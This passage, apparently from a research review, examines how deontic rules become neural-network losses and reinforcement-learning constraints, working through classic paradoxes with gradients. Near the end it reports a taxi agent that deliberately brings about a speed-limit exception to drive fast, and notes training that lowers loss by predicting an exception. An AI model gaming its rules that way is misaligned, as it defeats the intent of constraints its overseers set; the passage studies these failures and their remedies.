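Some evidence supports the claim that modal models are easier to inspect. The faulty camera is visible in the learned relation, and the code-review relations show which reviewers never name a certain type of bug. But to interpret a relation's matrix, a reader also has to know which entries the evidence tested. Some simpler methods, such as a lookup table or logistic regression, are at least as easy to read. None of the experiments tested the claim directly by asking people to find a fault with and without the relation.

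Sulc and Naddour also withdrew one finding about inspectability. They had interpreted the engine model's internal representation as evidence that the model had learned six operating regimes. A check showed that the regimes could be identified slightly better from the raw input (92.9%) than from the learned representation (92.1%).

Sulc introduced the method in December 2025 with four case studies, on grammar rules, unfamiliar inputs, trust between agents and deception in negotiations. The revised paper replaced all four. The grammar study had measured how much accuracy an ordinary neural network lost when prohibitions were enforced on it. Its ten rules were deliberately too strict. One, for example, banned any verb directly after a word like "the". At the highest penalty weight, violations fell from 2,000 to 1,264 per 10,000 words, and accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.5%. The baseline had no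 penalty, so the result doesn't show whether □ works better than a plain penalty.

As of December 2026, no other research group appears to have published a replication. *Modal Logical Neural Networks for Financial AI* (2026) applies the method to compliance and market surveillance, but is also Sulc's work. In *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories*, El Harzli and colleagues independently connect modal logics with neural networks, but they prove theorems about what networks can express and do not test modal losses. Repeating Sulc's studies would take few resources, since the code is public and most of the tasks are small.

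## Conflicting duties, broken duties and exceptions

Logicians test deontic logics on a set of standard puzzles in which reasonable rules lead to absurd duties. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) sorts the puzzles into three groups: duties that clash, unwanted duties that follow from others, and duties that depend on conditions, such as someone having broken a rule. A loss avoids some of these absurdities because it measures how well a rule is satisfied without deriving anything from it, but summing losses causes other problems.

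### Two duties that clash

Suppose the car is waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it. One rule forbids moving on red and another requires the car to make way. In standard deontic logic, two contradictory duties make everything obligatory. A training loss just adds the two penalties:

−log m − log(1 − m),

where m is the output for "move". The slope with respect to the logit is 2m − 1, so training settles at m = 0.5. If m sets the throttle, the car creeps forward, which neither obeys the light nor clears the way. If the car moves with probability m, it obeys one of the duties, but chance decides which.

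The clash is also easy to miss. The gradient is zero at an output of 0.5, as it is after successful training, and an undecided network also outputs 0.5. The remaining loss of 1.39 is a sign of the clash, but averaging over thousands of images can hide it. Recording each rule's gradient separately would reveal the clash, because the two gradients are −0.5 and 0.5. Crossed truth bounds, as in modal losses, could also reveal it.

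Joining the rules into one formula can make the problem worse. Suppose the network outputs probabilities of 0.9 for "red", 0.9 for "siren" and 0.5 for "move". The formula "if red, do not move, and if there is a siren, move" then holds with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. Its semantic loss has no gradient on "move", but pushes the logits of "red" and "siren" down with a gradient of 0.45 each. Training therefore makes the network less likely to detect the red light and the siren. With two separate loss terms, the gradient on each of these logits is only 0.08.

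In Sartre's dilemma, a man ought to join the French resistance and also ought to stay at home with his aged mother. With outputs j for joining and s for staying, and a third penalty because he cannot do both, the loss is

−log j − log s − log(1 − js).

The loss is lowest wherever js = 0.5, for example when both outputs are 0.71. Rounding those outputs gives "join and stay", which is impossible. In their answer-set encoding, Gupta and colleagues let each duty switch off the other, and the solver finds two solutions, one in which he joins and one in which he stays. Each solution fully obeys one duty, but the encoding doesn't settle which he should choose. The encoding is entirely symbolic, and Gupta and colleagues demonstrate it on worked examples without training anything.

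Weights can resolve a conflict between two duties, much as a penalty weight resolves one between a rule and the task. If making way has weight 3 and the red light has weight 1, the total penalty is lowest at m = 0.75 with logarithmic penalties and at m = 1 with linear ones, so after rounding the car follows the heavier duty in both cases. With equal weights, the total linear penalty is the same for every m, so its gradient is zero.

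Weights become less reliable as the number of duties grows, because they add up, so three lesser duties can together match a greater one. Hatschka and colleagues use weak constraints, which are rules that a solver may break with a penalty. Each has a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight of violations at the highest level, and uses lower levels only to break ties. In Plato's dilemma, somebody has a duty to meet a friend for dinner, and then their child needs to go to hospital. If the duty to the child is at level 3 and the dinner is at level 2, the duty to the child takes priority over any number of dinners. Weights still add up among duties at the same level.

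A summed loss has no priority levels, so enough minor duties can outweigh a major one. If one duty with weight 10 requires an output to be false and eleven duties with weight 1 require it to be true, the logarithmic penalties are minimised at an output of 11/21 ≈ 0.52, which favours the eleven lesser duties.

### A duty that applies once another is broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only after somebody has broken another duty. In "Do not move on red. If you do, move slowly", the second rule is the contrary-to-duty obligation. Suppose the light is certainly red, and the outputs are 0.9 for "move" and 0.2 for "slow". The second rule fails only if the car moves and is not slow, so it holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The table shows how semantic loss changes the logits.

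| Rule | Probability that it holds | Pull on "move" | Pull on "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not move | 0.10 | down 0.90 | none |
| if moving, move slowly | 0.28 | down 0.26 | up 0.51 |

Slowing the car or stopping it reduces the penalty for the second rule. Stopping satisfies this rule vacuously, which is desirable here because the first rule also requires the car to stop. Together, the two penalties rank the outcomes correctly because waiting breaks no rule, moving slowly breaks one, and moving fast breaks both.

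Standard deontic logic has more trouble with such rules. In Chisholm's paradox, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. The logic derives both that he ought to tell them and that he ought not to. When the rules are written as losses, "go" is set to 0 because Jones doesn't go. The rule that he tells them if he goes then has no gradient, and the rule that he doesn't tell them if he stays lowers "tell". The duty to go still counts as broken, but no contradiction follows.

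The weakness of the loss is that the pull on "slow" shrinks as "move" falls. After eight training steps of size 1 on the logits with both rules, "move" has fallen to 0.10, but "slow" is still below 0.5 and the pull on it has dropped from 0.51 to 0.03. The network may learn little about how to drive in the situation that the second rule covers, so it might still drive fast on a new image where it wrongly decides to move.

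Logicians introduced conditional obligations, "A is obligatory given B", for cases like this. A matching loss is −log P(slow | move), the negative logarithm of the probability that the car is slow, given that it moves. If the outputs are independent, this is −log 0.2. The loss pulls "slow" up by 0.80 however rarely the car moves, and only the first rule affects "move".

Forrester's paradox adds a further complication. Its rules are that one must not kill, and that if one kills, one ought to kill gently. Since killing gently is killing, standard deontic logic concludes that a killer ought to kill. The car has the same problem if its output is "moves slowly" instead of "slow", because moving slowly is moving. Call this output q. The second rule and the definition together require m and q to be both true or both false, which has probability

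mq + (1 − m)(1 − q).

If m is 0.6 and q is 0.9, the loss for this formula pulls "move" up by 0.33, and the prohibition pulls it down by 0.6 times its weight. With a weight of 0.5, the upward pull is stronger, and training approaches q = 1 and m = 0.67, so the car drives slowly through the red light. Standing still would have zero loss, but training does not reach that solution from these starting values. With a weight above 1, this local minimum disappears.

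### Weights as prices

The order "wait, move slowly, move fast" is guaranteed only if nothing rewards driving through the red light. Suppose moving on red carries a penalty of 3 and moving fast adds another 2, while the task rewards the car for the time it saves. The table gives the net penalty for each action.

| Reward for driving through slowly; fast | Wait | Move slowly | Move fast | Cheapest |
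|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1; 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | wait |
| 4; 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | move slowly |
| 4; 8 | 0 | −1 | −3 | move fast |

The weights are the same in every row, but in the last two the car breaks the prohibition because the reward for saving time outweighs the penalty. To rank the prohibition above saving time, the designer has to know the largest possible reward for breaking it and set the penalty higher. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that no penalty is guaranteed to be high enough if rewards have no upper limit.

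Cancelling the reward whenever the agent breaks a rule does not solve the problem either. As Alcaraz notes, an agent facing a negative reward could then raise it to zero by breaking a rule, and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

### Post the letter or burn it

In Ross's paradox, somebody has a duty to post a letter. Posting the letter implies "post it or burn it", so standard deontic logic derives a duty to post it or burn it, which they could fulfil by burning it. Semantic loss has a similar property, because under its monotonicity axiom a weaker constraint never has a higher loss. With output probabilities of 0.3 for "post" and 0.6 for "burn", "post" has a loss of 1.20, while "post or burn" holds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72 and has a loss of 0.33.

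This is harmless if the designer trains only on "post the letter". That loss has no gradient on "burn", and training doesn't minimise the loss of a consequence unless someone adds it to the list of rules.

If a program adds rules that follow from its existing ones, the added rules can encourage actions that the originals did not. For example, "post the letter" implies "post or burn the letter". The loss for "post or burn" pulls "post" up by 0.12 and "burn" up by 0.23, so it mainly encourages burning the letter. The original rule still raises "post", but neither rule lowers "burn". A compliance score that counts derived rules has a similar flaw, because it gives credit for burning the letter.

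Hatschka and colleagues avoid the unwanted duty by attaching obligations to named actions instead of to every formula that follows from them. Their program has two solutions, and neither contains a duty to burn the letter. In one, the agent both posts and burns the letter. Adding the fact that nobody can do both removes that solution.

The Good Samaritan paradox causes a problem for losses even without derived rules. Its premise is "it ought to be that Jones helps Smith, who has been robbed". If a designer writes this as "Smith has been robbed and Jones helps him", training also raises the score for "Smith has been robbed". Similarly, "the light is red and the car waits" would train the network to predict red lights everywhere. Gupta and colleagues also give the conditional reading, "if Smith has been robbed, Jones ought to help him". This form is safer for a loss, though training could still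 lower the score for "Smith has been robbed".

### Exceptions

"If you move on red, move slowly" and "do not move on red, except slowly" have different meanings, but their Boolean formulas are equivalent. Both fail only when the light is red and the car moves without being slow, so they have the same semantic loss. The first is a contrary-to-duty rule, so "do not move on red" remains as a separate penalty and moving slowly on red still counts as a violation. The second is an exception that replaces that penalty, so moving slowly on red is allowed.

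Hatschka and colleagues illustrate the difference between a broken duty and an exception with rules for a cottage. It must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence of any colour. A white fence inland is better than a black one but still breaks the first rule, whereas a fence by the sea breaks no rule. In the encoding used by Gupta and colleagues, a violation switches off the duty it violates, just as an exception would. The solver can then find a consistent solution, but the programmer has to add a label to record the violation.

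Exceptions give training another way to lower the loss without correcting the behavior. Suppose the car must not move on red unless a police officer waves it through. With red certain, 0.9 for "move" and 0.2 for "officer waving", the rule holds with probability 0.28, as before. The gradient of semantic loss pushes the logit for "officer waving" up by 0.51 and the logit for "move" down by only 0.26, so training mainly teaches the network to predict a waving officer rather than to stop the car. Labeling whether an officer is waving, or blocking the gradient to that prediction, would prevent this.

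In 2011, Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues, in *Embedding Normative Reasoning into Neural Symbolic Systems*, built exceptions into the network itself. They start from input/output logic, in which a norm is a pair of a condition and a duty. Their translation works like this:

1. Each condition becomes an input neuron, each rule a hidden neuron and each duty an output neuron.
2. Positive connections run from a rule's conditions to the rule, and from the rule to its duty.
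3. If one rule has priority over another, its distinguishing conditions get negative connections to the weaker rule and switch it off.
4. Permissions get no neuron of their own. They only switch off the prohibitions they override.

In robot football, one rule says "do not use your hands" and another says "the goalkeeper may use its hands inside its own area". In the network, the permission switches off the prohibition without making the goalkeeper use its hands. Exceptions with two conditions need care. If "goalkeeper" and "inside own area" each switch off the prohibition on their own, a defender inside the area may also use its hands. A designer can avoid this by splitting the prohibition into two rules, one for players who are not goalkeepers and one for players outside their own area.

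A duty and its opposite have separate output neurons, so a dilemma produces two active outputs instead of one output at 0.5. The network outputs what the robot ought to do but does not choose an action.

All the connection weights are differentiable, so backpropagation can adjust them from examples. The rules and their priorities are symbolic only until they are translated into the network, and training can then change them.

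The experiments give little evidence that the network learns norms well. Boella and colleagues used 29 rules with 16 outputs. They built 20 of the rules into the network and trained it on examples that followed all 29. The network got every output right in 5.38% of test cases, compared with 5.13% for a network with random starting weights. It got 49.19% of individual outputs right, compared with 45.25%, although random guessing would get about half right. When they built in more of the rules, the share of fully correct cases rose to as much as 91.18%, so most of that success must come from the rules that people wrote.

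### Norms in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses rewards for an agent's actions and their consequences to teach it a policy, which determines its action in each situation. Two recent systems keep norms separate from the reward so that a high reward cannot offset a violation. Both work with tables of values, and neither computes a gradient through a rule.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) expresses a duty as a probability condition, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering a hazard first". The algorithm starts with a policy that meets this condition. For each situation, it then removes the actions whose probability of success is too low and picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward. The algorithm needs to know the probability of every outcome of every action.

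Makarova and Abbas argue that, without random exploration, the algorithm always ends with a policy that satisfies the duty and that no single permitted change can improve. As written, the filter leaves a gap in the proof, because it evaluates a new action using the old policy's success probabilities. Suppose a robot can walk to the goal or stay where it is for a higher reward. Staying for one step doesn't change its chance of reaching the goal later, so the filter allows it. But if the robot always stays, it never reaches the goal. Checking the complete new policy would detect this, and Makarova and Abbas list such a check among their test criteria.

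Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two problems, with four and six situations. It found the best permitted policy for the smaller problem. On the larger one, under a duty to reach a certain place with probability at least 0.3, it got stuck at a policy with an expected reward of 26.0, when the best was 78.7. Random exploration helped, but with the stricter duty about hazards, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy. Makarova and Abbas do not yet deal with conflicting norms. If no policy meets the required probability, the algorithm has no policy to start from.

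Alcaraz's system handles both conflicts and exceptions. A symbolic judge represents each norm and its exceptions as a graph of arguments that attack one another. For example, "this vehicle is a taxi" defeats the ban on stopping on the road, but "there is a parking space nearby" defeats that argument and restores the ban. After each action, the judge reports how many norms the agent has violated. The agent learns each action's expected reward and expected number of violations. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it picks the one with the highest expected reward.

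This makes compliance a strict priority, like Hatschka's levels. If every action breaks a norm, the agent breaks as few as possible. But the basic version counts all norms equally, so the agent would run one red light to avoid two parking offences. Alcaraz suggests ranking or weighting the norms, and notes that with weights, enough minor violations can outweigh a major one.

Driving a simulated taxi on a 10-by-10 grid, the agent earned a reward of 77 out of a possible 79 without violations. In a second version, where waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, it reached the maximum of 140.5. A variant of the agent that could tolerate one expected violation in return for more reward took a short cut over the pavement, so it was again trading compliance with the norm for reward.

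The agent with the perfect score had also found a way around the speed limit. The limit did not apply when a taxi with a passenger was running late in the evening, so the agent waited for the evening before picking up its passenger and then drove fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, meaning that an agent brings about an exception to use it. The judge records no violation because the exception applies. Better perception would not help, since the agent changes the facts themselves.

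Alcaraz's remedies make the agent responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. Breaking the norm under that exception then counts against the agent. For example, a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late might wait at a busy stop either to let more passengers on or just to be allowed to speed. The strictest version counts the speeding against the tram in both cases. A more permissive version accepts the exception if it arises while the agent pursues another legitimate goal, but the designer has to specify which situations count as goals.

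Alcaraz compared these methods on six small examples. An agent that only maximised its reward behaved correctly in one of them, and agents using the three remedies did so in four, five and all six. The examples have no randomness, and Alcaraz designed them to cover the cases in the definition of norm avoidance, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the last method implements that definition. That method covers only exceptions that an agent creates for itself, so two agents could still create exceptions for each other.
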